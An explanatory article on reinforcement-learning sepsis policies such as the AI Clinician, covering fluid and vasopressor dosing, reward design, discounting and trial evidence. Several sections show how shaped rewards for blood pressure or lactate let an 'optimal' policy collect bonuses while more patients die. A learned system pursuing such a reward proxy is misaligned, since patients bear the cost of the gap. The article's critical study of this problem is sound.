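# What "optimal" means in learned sepsis treatment policies: how rewards are defined, why the result can be unsound, and how to find out before use

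## What does a learned sepsis policy decide, and in what sense is it "optimal"?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors diagnose it when they suspect an infection and find evidence that an organ, such as the kidneys or the lungs, is failing. In the United States, at least 1.7 million adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 die of it, according to government figures reported by Medical Xpress (2023). In septic shock, the most dangerous form, blood pressure stays low even after the patient has received fluid. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) puts the mortality of septic shock at about 38.5% even in developed countries.

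Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to improve on this with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results appear late. An algorithm uses the records of past intensive-care patients to produce a *learned policy*, a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. For sepsis, the rule usually sets how much intravenous fluid to give over the next few hours and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors still decide on antibiotics, surgery and all other care. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Researchers in this field routinely call such policies "optimal", but they use the word in a technical sense, and a policy can be optimal in that sense while recommending treatment that no intensive-care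 doctor would give.

### Two doses, each with a harm on either side

Fluid raises blood pressure by increasing the volume of circulating blood, and vasopressors raise it by constricting the vessels, the trial investigator Wesley Self told Becker's Hospital Review in *New practices to increase blood pressure emerge from national sepsis study*. Their effects overlap because norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, also moves blood out of the veins and back towards the heart, according to the review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*. A doctor can therefore often reach the same pressure with more of one treatment and less of the other.

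Too little fluid and vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) lists the consequences of critically low blood pressure as irreversible organ injury, circulatory collapse and death. Too much fluid leaks out of the vessels and collects in the tissues, including the lungs, where it hinders breathing. Too much vasopressor can disturb the heart's rhythm and cut off blood flow to tissues. Some of these harms take days to appear, which is one reason to treat the problem as a sequence of decisions.

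### What guidance asks for, and how firmly

The main international guidance is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). Its panel writes "recommend" when it thinks nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, and "suggest" when the balance of benefit and harm may vary with the patient or hospital. The panel also grades how certain the evidence is for each statement. Blood pressure here means mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury.

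| Decision in adults with septic shock | The panel's position | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fluid | At least 30 mL per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Suggest | Low |
| Order of treatment | Fluid first, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Suggest | Very low |
| More fluid after 30 mL/kg, if blood flow to the tissues is still poor | Either a liberal or a restrictive approach | Suggest | Low |
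| Pressure target | MAP of 65 mmHg at first, rather than higher | Recommend | Moderate |
| Pressure target from age 65 | MAP of 60–65 mmHg | Suggest | Low |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine rather than dopamine | Recommend | High |
| After the acute phase | Active removal of fluid, for instance with diuretics | Suggest | Very low |

The panel makes firm recommendations about which drug to start with and against a high blood pressure target. It offers only suggestions about fluid volume, which is half of what a learned policy decides, and it accepts two opposite approaches after the first 30 mL/kg.

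The trials explain the hesitation. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports CLOVERS, a trial that assigned 1,563 adults at 60 American centres either to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. The restrictive group received about two litres less. By day 90, 14.0% of that group had died before going home, against 14.9% of the liberal group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Sepsis* notes that an earlier trial, CLASSIC, also found no significant difference in deaths between a restrictive strategy and its comparator.

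ARISE FLUIDS appeared in June 2026, too late for the guideline panel to use. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 emergency patients in three countries, most of whom had not yet received 30 mL/kg of fluid. Over the next 24 hours, one group received a median of 1.1 litres of fluid with early vasopressors, and the other received 2.2 litres with later vasopressors. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with the restrictive approach (0.6% against 5.0%), though the investigators warn that doctors knew each patient's group and may have reported it unevenly. Deaths by day 90 were slightly more common with the restrictive approach (16.4% against 14.4%). The uncertainty range for deaths runs from 15% fewer with early vasopressors to 54% more, so the trial does not rule out a difference that would matter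 to patients. Peter Jones, one of the investigators, concluded in a statement from MRINZ, a New Zealand research institute, that clinicians can safely use either strategy.

The evidence on blood pressure points more clearly in one direction. *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) compared a MAP target of 80–85 with one of 65–70 in 776 patients and found no significant difference in deaths at 28 or 90 days. At 90 days, 43.8% of the high-target group and 42.3% of the low-target group had died (Medical Xpress, *ISICEM*, 2014). More patients in the high-target group developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (6.7% against 2.8%, as The Hospitalist reported).

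Endo and colleagues tested the same two ranges in Japanese patients aged 65 or over in the OPTPRESS trial. By day 90, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group. The safety committee stopped the trial early, and trials stopped early for a large effect tend to overstate it. The high-target patients were also somewhat frailer at the outset, although adjusting for such differences left the result much the same. Even allowing for both problems, the trial does not support high targets in older patients. Yoshimoto, Fukui and colleagues (2022) had pooled three earlier trials with 3,357 patients in *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock* and found no significant difference between lower and higher targets.

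Doctors disagree about how much of this is settled. The 2026 paper *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* treats the case for earlier vasopressors as settled and only the details as open. That is hard to reconcile with the result of the ARISE FLUIDS trial, at least if the goal is to have more patients alive and at home.

These trials compared group averages, so they would show no difference if extra fluid helped some patients and harmed as many others. The best argument for a learned policy is that it might tell these patients apart, which a trial of two fixed strategies cannot do. It is uncertain, though, whether patients differ in this way. Peake and colleagues checked whether the effect of fluid varied by age, sex, lactate, severity, source of infection or earlier fluid, and found no important differences. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial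 pressure* (2025) reanalyzes the 2014 trial to examine the same question for pressure targets.

### The vocabulary, on one patient

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to turn sepsis care into a problem an algorithm can solve. It uses the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital, and divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the algorithm chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments.

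In a hypothetical example, a woman with septic shock has a MAP of 58 at 08:00 and raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. She has already received two litres of fluid. These facts and any others the algorithm receives about her make up her *state*. An *action* is a treatment for the next four hours. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only two actions, another litre of fluid or a moderate dose of norepinephrine.

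The *reward* is the number that the algorithm receives after a step. In Gottesman and colleagues' set-up it is zero until the record ends, then positive if the patient survived and negative if she died; take +100 and −100. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over her stay, with later ones counted slightly less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a patient who goes through three steps and survives has a return of $0.95^2 \times 100$, or about 90.

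A *policy* assigns actions to states. The *clinicians' policy* is the doctors' recorded pattern of treatment, which is rarely uniform. For patients in the same state, perhaps half the doctors gave fluid and half gave norepinephrine. The *value* of a policy is the average return expected from following it.

To find the best action at 08:00 the algorithm has to look past noon. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the equation, in which $Q^*(s,a)$ stands for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible ever after:

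$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

In words, the worth of a dose now is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best treatment in whatever state $s'$ comes next, averaged over the possible next states. Suppose that by noon the woman will be either recovering, a state worth 80 under the best later treatment, or deteriorating, a state worth 10. In the records, 50% of similar patients were recovering at noon after fluid and 60% after norepinephrine. Then:

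- fluid: $0.95 \times (0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 10) \approx 42.8$
- norepinephrine: $0.95 \times (0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 10) = 49.4$

The optimal policy names norepinephrine. Doctors who split evenly between the two at 08:00, and treated perfectly from noon, would average about 46.

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games and simulated robotics, where a program can learn by trial and error over millions of attempts. Researchers can't let a program experiment on people in septic shock, so they use *offline reinforcement learning*, which derives the policy from stored records alone. The algorithm can compare treatments because doctors treat similar patients differently. If doctors had always given fluid to patients in this patient's state, the records would contain no information about norepinephrine in that state. But the algorithm can never test a treatment that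 looks promising, and Riachi and colleagues describe how offline methods tend to overrate treatments that rarely appear in the records. Even the new policy's performance has to be estimated from records of other people's decisions, a procedure called off-policy evaluation.

### Optimal given what?

Riachi and colleagues define an agent's actions as optimal relative to the reward its designers chose and the picture of the world they assumed. For a policy learned offline, optimality also depends on the data. An optimal sepsis policy is therefore the one with the highest expected return given a particular reward, model of the patient and set of records. An expected return of 49.4 is higher than one of 42.8, but neither number is guaranteed to describe a patient, and the numbers can be wrong in three separate ways.

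A designer who finds survival too distant a signal might add 10 points to the reward whenever MAP reaches 80 by the next reading. Suppose that a high dose of norepinephrine always achieves this and the other treatments never do, but that only 50% of patients are recovering at noon after the high dose. The high dose is now worth $10 + 42.8 = 52.8$, the most of the three treatments. The optimal policy therefore prescribes it even though fewer patients recover on it, and the algorithm has made no mistake. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that rewarding only blood-pressure targets may lead to excessive vasopressor dosing. OPTPRESS gives a measure of the harm that aiming for a pressure of 80 can do.

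The model of the patient can be wrong even when the reward is sound. Suppose, with the original reward, that half of the patients in this state have weak hearts, a fact missing from the algorithm's input. After fluid, 30% of the patients with weak hearts and 70% of the others are recovering at noon. After norepinephrine, 60% of both groups are recovering. The overall figures are the same as before, so the policy still prescribes norepinephrine for everyone. That is the wrong choice for patients with healthy hearts, for whom fluid is worth about 56 and norepinephrine 49.4. Gottesman and colleagues also use the heart as an example in their 2019 guidelines, arguing that neither a clinician nor an algorithm can dose vasopressors well without knowing about a patient's heart condition.

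Even if the reward and the model are both right, the 60% could still be wrong. If it came from five patients, three of whom recovered, one different outcome would have made it 40%. Norepinephrine's value would then have dropped to about 36, and the recommendation would have switched to fluid. More records fix that kind of error but not *confounding by severity*. Sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often, so treatment looks harmful, however many records there are, unless the algorithm can tell how sick each patient was.

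Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. Even if the reward captured everything patients want, a policy learned from only five cases would still be bad. If nobody recorded a patient's weak heart, having a million records would not make up for the omission.

### What it means for clinicians to refuse a recommendation

Doctors may decline to endorse a learned policy's advice for different reasons. The advice may depart from usual practice or contradict a guideline or a trial, or experts who look at the particular patient may judge it wrong.

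Departure from usual practice is the easiest to measure, since the records show what doctors did, but it proves the least. Gottesman and colleagues noted in 2019 that clinicians still vary widely in how they manage sepsis, so "usual practice" is often an average of conflicting approaches. Usual practice can also miss its own targets. Endo and colleagues found that mean arterial pressures (MAP) in their control group ran above the intended 65–70 mmHg, as they had in previous trials. A learned policy that cut vasopressors in patients aged over 65 until MAP settled at 62 mmHg would depart from what those doctors did but agree with the 2026 guideline. A policy that never departed from practice could do little to improve it except make it more consistent. However, the further a policy departs from what doctors did, the fewer records bear on it. For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues expect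 the method to be more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones. Departure is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence before following a policy's advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

Some conflicts between a policy's advice and guidelines or trials are more serious than others. Holding a 78-year-old at a MAP of 80–85 goes against a strong recommendation and against a trial in which that target came with about eleven more deaths per hundred patients. Giving less than 30 mL/kg of fluid goes against only a suggestion based on low-certainty evidence, and is close to what the vasopressor group in ARISE FLUIDS received, a median of 18 mL/kg before randomisation and 7 more in the next six hours, with no detectable loss of days at home. Many of a learned policy's decisions fall outside the trials. The records that Gottesman and colleagues used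 cover up to 20 four-hour steps, but Peake and colleagues controlled treatment for at most 24 hours and Endo and colleagues for 72, so neither trial tested how much fluid to give at the seventh step or what pressure to aim for at the nineteenth.

Expert review can cover those cases and catch what the records leave out, such as the weak heart in the example, but experts disagree. When McMaster University's literature service asked clinicians to comment on the trial by Peake and colleagues, an infectious-disease specialist thought the debate over fluids could be put aside. An intensive-care specialist thought the same figures suggested that early, unrestricted fluid might offer a substantially better chance of survival. An emergency doctor objected that the fluids group had not received the 30 mL/kg that American rules call for. If specialists disagree this much about a randomised trial, one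 reviewer's rejection of one four-hour dose is weak evidence against it. The evidence is much stronger when several reviewers independently reject the dose for the same clinical reason, without knowing whether a doctor or an algorithm proposed it.

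## How does survival become a number to maximise?

The AI Clinician learned from one reward per patient, which was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and −100 if not. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the method in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), gives the reasons for many of the details and reports some odd recommendations that he found when he looked at individual patients. Turning survival into a number took a series of decisions, and several of them affect which treatment comes out as optimal.

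### From patient records to a table of probabilities

The researchers took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC, covering 2001 to 2012. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, vital signs, blood tests, ventilator settings, urine output, a score for earlier illnesses, and the fluid and vasopressors the patient received. They used up to 72 hours of each stay, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after, and divided it into four-hour steps.

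Forty-eight measurements can combine in too many ways for a computer to list, so a clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group became a state. Two further states mark the end of a record, one for survival and one for death.

For the actions, the researchers took the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step. "None" is the first level for each, and they split the doses above zero into four groups of roughly equal size. The thesis gives the levels, with every vasopressor converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute:

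| Level | Fluid in 4 hours (mL) | Share of steps | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 23% | None | 83% |
| 2 | Up to 50 | 19% | Up to 0.08 | 4% |
| 3 | 50–180 | 20% | 0.08–0.22 | 4% |
| 4 | 180–530 | 19% | 0.22–0.45 | 4% |
| 5 | Over 530 | 19% | Over 0.45 | 5% |

For each state and each of the 25 combinations of treatment levels, the researchers then counted which states patients were in four hours later. If 40 patients in one state received the same treatment and 10 of them moved to a second state, the model gives that move a probability of 25%. The researchers estimated these probabilities from 80% of the admissions and used the other 20% to choose among 500 versions of the model, each with different clusters.

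### How the algorithm finds the policy

Once the table of probabilities exists, the search for the best policy needs no more patients. It relies on the Bellman equation, the rule behind the choice between fluid and norepinephrine at 08:00, here in the form that gives the value of a state under any policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s',s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

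Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses treatment $a$ in state $s$, $T(s',s,a)$ is the probability that the patient then moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. As before, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but this equation averages over the treatments the policy might choose instead of assuming the best one. $R(s')$ is nonzero only when $s'$ is one of the two end states.

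Suppose that 90% of patients in one state go next to the survival state and 10% to the death state. That state is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 = 80$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state whose patients all move there next is worth 79.2, and the state before that is worth 78.4. In this way, a reward given only at the end of a record contributes to the value of every earlier state, back to the first dose.

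The AI Clinician's algorithm, called policy iteration, starts from a random policy and solves the equation for every state. Then, in each state, it switches to the treatment with the highest expected return. Those switches change the expected returns, so the algorithm recalculates them and switches again until no further change would raise them. The resulting policy is certain to be the best for this table of probabilities, but the procedure doesn't test whether the table is right.

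### What a survivor is worth

A patient whose record lasts $n$ steps yields a return of $100 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}$ after surviving and the same number with a minus sign after dying:

| Steps in the record | Hours | Return, survivor | Return, non-survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | −100 |
| 6 | 24 | 95.1 | −95.1 |
| 14 | 56 | 87.8 | −87.8 |
| 18 | 72 | 84.3 | −84.3 |

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) to a published critique, gives the average record length as about 14 steps. Because of the discount, a survivor with a one-day record is worth about 11 points more than one with a three-day record, and a later death is penalised less than an early one.

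Komorowski chose a discount factor of 0.99 because he considered a delayed death as bad as an immediate one, and because smaller factors leave little of the reward after 72 hours. At 0.9, a survivor with 18 steps would yield only 17 points. Even at 0.99, discounting can favour a treatment with shorter records over one with higher survival. If one treatment gives 80% survival with one-day records and another gives 83% with three-day records, their expected returns are $(0.80 - 0.20) \times 95.1 \approx 57.1$ and $(0.83 - 0.17) \times 84.3 \approx 55.6$. The optimal policy therefore chooses the first treatment, although three more patients in every hundred die.

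*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician's model as a test problem for new algorithms and set the discount factor to 1 to put survival ahead of speed. Without a discount, rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death give an expected return of $200p - 100$, where $p$ is the probability of survival, so the policy with the highest return also has the highest survival in the model. *ICU-Sepsis* uses 1 for survival and 0 for death instead, which ranks policies in the same order.

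Komorowski noticed that a single death in a large group could make the policy avoid an otherwise good treatment, and suggested looking for better values for the reward and the penalty. Changing these values seems unlikely to help much, because with only two outcomes and a discount factor close to 1, almost any pair ranks the treatments the same way as long as survival gets the higher value. A single death can change the policy's choice because the treatments' estimated values are so close together.

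### The reward at the end of the record

The discount counts steps in the record, and the record stops after three days at most. A death on day 80 after an 18-step record therefore counts as −84.3, the same as a death on day 4 after a record of that length. The model also treats the last recorded dose as leading directly to survival or death, however ill the patient still was.

Komorowski traced one strange recommendation to this cause. In one of the 750 states, patients had an average MAP of about 101, far above the usual target, and had already accumulated 20 litres of excess fluid. Nearly 80% of the treatments doctors gave in this state included fluid but no vasopressor. The policy recommends almost another litre of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at level 4. Doctors had given that combination only about eight times, in 2.4% of cases. After it, 12.5% of patients moved straight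 to the survival state, compared with 3% after the most common treatment.

That 12.5% was one patient, who was still receiving both drugs when data collection ended and was alive at 90 days, so the model credited the final dose with the full 100 points. Komorowski also found the opposite error, in patients who looked well at the end of their records but died before day 90.

He considered discounting the reward for the time between the last record and the patient's death or discharge. At 0.99 per four hours, a reward of 100 points would shrink to 74 after five days, 16 after 30 days and 0.4 after 90 days. He worried that the algorithm might then fail to converge on a policy. Survival to day 90, which was the goal, would also count for almost nothing.

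### Whose survival counts

The researchers could use 90-day survival in MIMIC because the database links hospital records to an official register of deaths. They tested the policy on a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units. eRI does not record deaths after discharge, so they counted deaths in hospital instead.

In MIMIC, 18.9% of patients had died by day 90, while Komorowski and colleagues put hospital deaths at 11.3%, so roughly two in five of the patients who score −100 under the 90-day rule would score +100 under the hospital rule. The thesis gives 8.9% for hospital deaths and 11.3% for deaths by day 28, which would raise that share to more than half. The researchers checked that the method performed well in MIMIC with either outcome. This is somewhat reassuring, but a treatment that kills patients after they leave hospital would still look harmless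 in the larger database.

They also removed patients whose doctors had stopped trying to keep them alive. Doctors often turn off vasopressors when they judge further treatment futile, and an algorithm trained on those cases would learn from decisions that no longer aimed at survival. The researchers inferred who these patients were by a rule, excluding anyone who had received a vasopressor at some point, was off it when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. Komorowski concedes that the rule probably misclassifies some patients, but after examining individual records he judged it more reliable than the databases' "code status" entries, which record whether staff should resuscitate a patient.

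Because the exclusion rule depends on who died, it makes stopping a vasopressor near the end of the record look safer than it was. If a doctor stops the drug too early and the patient dies that night, the rule removes the case from the data, but if the patient lives, the case stays in and counts in favour of stopping. The rule also misses patients who never had a vasopressor and died after doctors withdrew a ventilator. They stay in the data with a reward of −100, as if their last treatment had been an attempt to save them.

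### Which treatments the policy may choose

The 752 states and 25 treatments make 18,800 combinations, 72.5% of which never occur in the training data. Nearly a third of the others occur only once. Without a filter, the algorithm would recommend some of these rare treatments because one or two patients who received them happened to survive. The researchers therefore discarded every combination that occurred five times or fewer, by the thesis's count, which left an average of about five treatments per state.

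In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues present this as a safety measure, since the policy can then choose only among treatments that doctors gave relatively often. But in 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time, and they had chosen it more than half the time in only 15.6% of states.

According to Komorowski, the policy would have put patients on vasopressors about 70% of the time without the restriction, compared with about 30% with it. Both versions used the same reward. The unrestricted policy was also "optimal" for its own table of probabilities, but Komorowski rejected it as potentially less safe.

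Choudhary and colleagues tested whether a threshold of five is high enough. In their model, an optimal policy under that threshold achieves 96% survival, compared with 77% in the records used to build it. Simulated patients also spend an average of 24.8 steps in the model, compared with 13.3 for the real patients. They think the policy scores well by choosing rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. When they raised the threshold to 20, the best achievable survival fell to 88%. A gain of eleven percentage points would still be extraordinary for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses, because the large trials of both have found little or no difference in deaths. The higher threshold therefore probably removes only part of the error.

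### What the policy recommended

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In eRI, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. The share of recorded steps that combined a vasopressor with little or no fluid (up to 50 mL in four hours) would have risen from 7% to 20%, while the share with no vasopressor and more than 180 mL of fluid would have fallen from 33% to 23%. When doctors' vasopressor doses differed from the recommended ones, they were lower 75% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, though such estimates have serious problems.

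The researchers describe the strategy as giving more patients a low dose of vasopressor, mostly below 0.22 µg/kg/min. This fits the American data better than the British data that Komorowski examined in his thesis. In 3,539 admissions to English intensive-care units, the policy recommended vasopressors about as often as doctors gave them, roughly half the time, but it chose one of the two highest dose levels in 24% of steps, compared with 10% for doctors. The comparison is rough because the English patients were sicker and some hospitals had recorded their infusions in the wrong units.

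Komorowski and colleagues saw their result as support for a growing view among intensive-care specialists that patients often receive too much fluid and get vasopressors too late. The CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS trials have since tested giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier, and found no reduction in deaths. The policy's general preference for vasopressors can therefore no longer count as a sign that the algorithm discovered something true. The trials don't refute the policy itself, because it varies its advice from patient to patient and continues past the first day.

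### The case for survival, and what it leaves out

A designer could also reward the algorithm during treatment for improving blood pressure or lactate. Komorowski decided against this because nobody knows the right blood pressure for an individual patient, and it may change over the course of the illness. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues add that treatments which improve a measurement in the short term can worsen survival later, and that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". They chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". They argue that reinforcement learning suits this goal because it can judge a series of decisions by a result that comes long after them.

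Their evidence on blood pressure was weaker than they suggested. They cite the 2014 trial by Asfar and colleagues as a case in which aiming for a better number led to worse survival, but that trial found no significant difference in deaths. The later OPTPRESS trial did find worse survival, at least in older patients. Their argument against rewarding measurements is a good one, but survival is very weak evidence about any single dose. The training data contain close to 200,000 treatment decisions from 13,666 admissions, with only one reward per admission, and the algorithm has to infer from those rewards which of a patient's 14 or so doses made a difference.

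The stronger objection is that patients care about more than being alive on day 90. Someone who walks out of hospital after a week scores +100, but so does someone who is still on a ventilator on day 90, needs dialysis for life, or dies on day 91. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake and colleagues counted days alive and out of hospital, which at least separates the patient who left after a week from the others.

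A survival reward also leaves out harms that rarely kill. The two blood pressure targets in the trial by Asfar and colleagues would earn nearly the same reward, even though more patients at the higher target developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that matters to those who have to live with it.

The patient's own wishes are also missing. Some people would accept long, invasive treatment for a small chance of survival, and others would refuse it. None of the model's 48 variables records this preference. The closest information in the databases is code status, which the model did not include. The policy therefore recommends the same treatment for two patients with the same readings, even if they want opposite things.

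This reward deducts nothing for treatment, so any estimated gain in survival, however small, justifies it. Komorowski describes a state in which the average MAP was 70 and doctors gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor 90% of the time. The policy recommends the lowest dose of vasopressor there, because the model's estimated value is 87.67 points for that dose and 87.49 for no treatment. Certain death and certain survival are 200 points apart, so the gap amounts to about one extra survivor per thousand patients, and the estimate for the vasopressor comes from roughly eight cases. If the reward had deducted a single point for starting a vasopressor, the policy would probably have recommended no treatment for these patients.

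## What happens when the reward also counts blood pressure, lactate or organ failure?

A reward for survival alone is hard to learn from because survival depends on much besides treatment. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

Suppose that about 80% of patients in a certain state survive, and that one of two treatments saves one extra patient in every hundred. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the better treatment has an expected return 2 points higher, but individual patients' returns have a standard deviation of 80. Even if researchers assigned the treatments at random, they would need about 12,800 patients on each before the difference was twice its standard error. The AI Clinician's training data contain 13,666 admissions across all 750 states.

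Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) noted in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* that a survival-only reward also slowed the training of their neural network. Many researchers therefore add *intermediate rewards*, which the algorithm receives during the stay when a measurement improves or worsens. Fewer other events come between a dose and the next lactate reading than between a dose and day 90, so the reading is easier to connect to the dose. Riachi and colleagues write that a survival reward is simpler and harder to get wrong, but that the algorithm needs more data to learn from it.

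### What a bonus costs in lives

Suppose 80% of patients survive with treatment A and 78% with treatment B, and the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. Without discounting, A has an expected return of $0.80 \times 100 - 0.20 \times 100 = 60$, and B has 56. A designer then adds 2 points for every four-hour step that ends with a MAP of at least 65. If this happens three times with B and never with A, B's return rises to $56 + 6 = 62$. The optimal policy is then to give B, although two more patients in every hundred die with B than with A.

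Survival and death are 200 points apart, so one extra survivor per hundred patients adds an average of 2 points per patient, the same as a single bonus. Three bonuses per patient therefore outweigh two extra survivors per hundred, and any bonus above 1.33 points would have led to the same choice. The total from bonuses also grows with the length of the stay. A patient whose blood pressure stays above 65 for 18 steps collects 36 points, as much as 18 extra survivors per hundred would add to the average. Xu and colleagues warn that a policy can collect such bonuses by keeping a patient stable without moving them towards discharge.

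The same conversion works for any reward that combines survival with measurements. Dividing the intermediate reward by the difference between the rewards for survival and death gives the number of additional survivors that would add the same amount of reward.

### Organ failure, lactate and blood pressure

The best-known mixed reward comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. It uses lactate and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, with higher scores for worse failure. Writing $\Delta$ for the change over one four-hour step, the reward is:

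$$r = -0.025 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\Delta\text{SOFA}=0,\ \text{SOFA}>0] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The first term is a small penalty when organ failure persists unchanged. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate adds or removes at most 2 points. At the end of the record, the algorithm receives +15 if the patient survived the intensive-care stay and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues kept the intermediate terms small so that they would not outweigh this final reward.

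*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two measurements, SOFA and lactate, but weights SOFA differently. It deducts 0.1 for every SOFA point at each step and 1 for every point by which SOFA rises. The lactate weight stays at 2, and the final reward is +25 or −25.

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the AI Clinician's +100 and −100 and added a penalty for low pressure:

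$$r = \min(0,\ \text{MAP} - 65)$$

A state with a MAP of 58 therefore costs 7 points at each visit, and any pressure of 65 or above costs nothing.

| Reward | Change in the patient | Points | Gap between survival and death | Worth as many points as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L | 1.52 | 30 | 5.1 survivors per 100 |
| Raghu and colleagues | SOFA falls by 1 | 0.125 | 30 | 0.4 survivors per 100 |
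| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies* | Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L | 1.52 | 50 | 3.0 survivors per 100 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies* | SOFA falls by 1 | 1 | 50 | 2.0 survivors per 100 |
| Drudi and colleagues | Avoiding four hours at a MAP of 58 | 7 | 200 | 3.5 survivors per 100 |

Relative to survival, the 2022 reward gives one point of SOFA five times as much weight as the 2017 reward does. Both teams say they chose their weights after trying several sets. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, calls most intermediate rewards ad hoc and says researchers rarely check whether maximising them is a reasonable clinical goal. In the 2017 reward, a fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate counts as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale. Drudi and colleagues' penalty subtracts 42 points for a full day at a MAP of 58, so the optimal policy would avoid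 such a day even if that meant about 20 more deaths per hundred patients. The penalty's threshold of 65 matches the guideline's initial target, but the guideline suggests 60–65 for patients aged 65 or over, and the penalty still subtracts 4 points for every four hours they spend at 61.

Capping the lactate term also means that a sudden rise in lactate followed by a slow fall earns a net reward. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the reward drops by 2.0 points. If lactate then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the reward increases by $4 \times 1.52 = 6.1$ points. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the total reward is 4.1 points higher, the same gain as saving about 14 more patients per hundred. When the algorithm compares two treatments, it therefore favours the one after which lactate follows this pattern.

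SOFA has a further weakness as a reward for vasopressor dosing, because the dose is part of the score. In the original version, an untreated patient with a MAP below 70 scores 1 for circulation, while a patient on norepinephrine scores 3 at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 above that. Starting the drug therefore worsens the score by two or three points even if it restores the patient's pressure. With the 2022 weights, the resulting penalty is as large as the penalty for losing four to six survivors per hundred patients. Drudi and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, encourages vasopressor use, since a vasopressor is often the quickest way to get pressure above 65.

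In *MedGym*, a simulator for testing treatment algorithms, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) use a reward that combines a smoothed version of SOFA with an explicit penalty for vasopressor use. They report lactate separately as a safety measure, so readers can see any trade-off between reward and lactate that a single total would hide.

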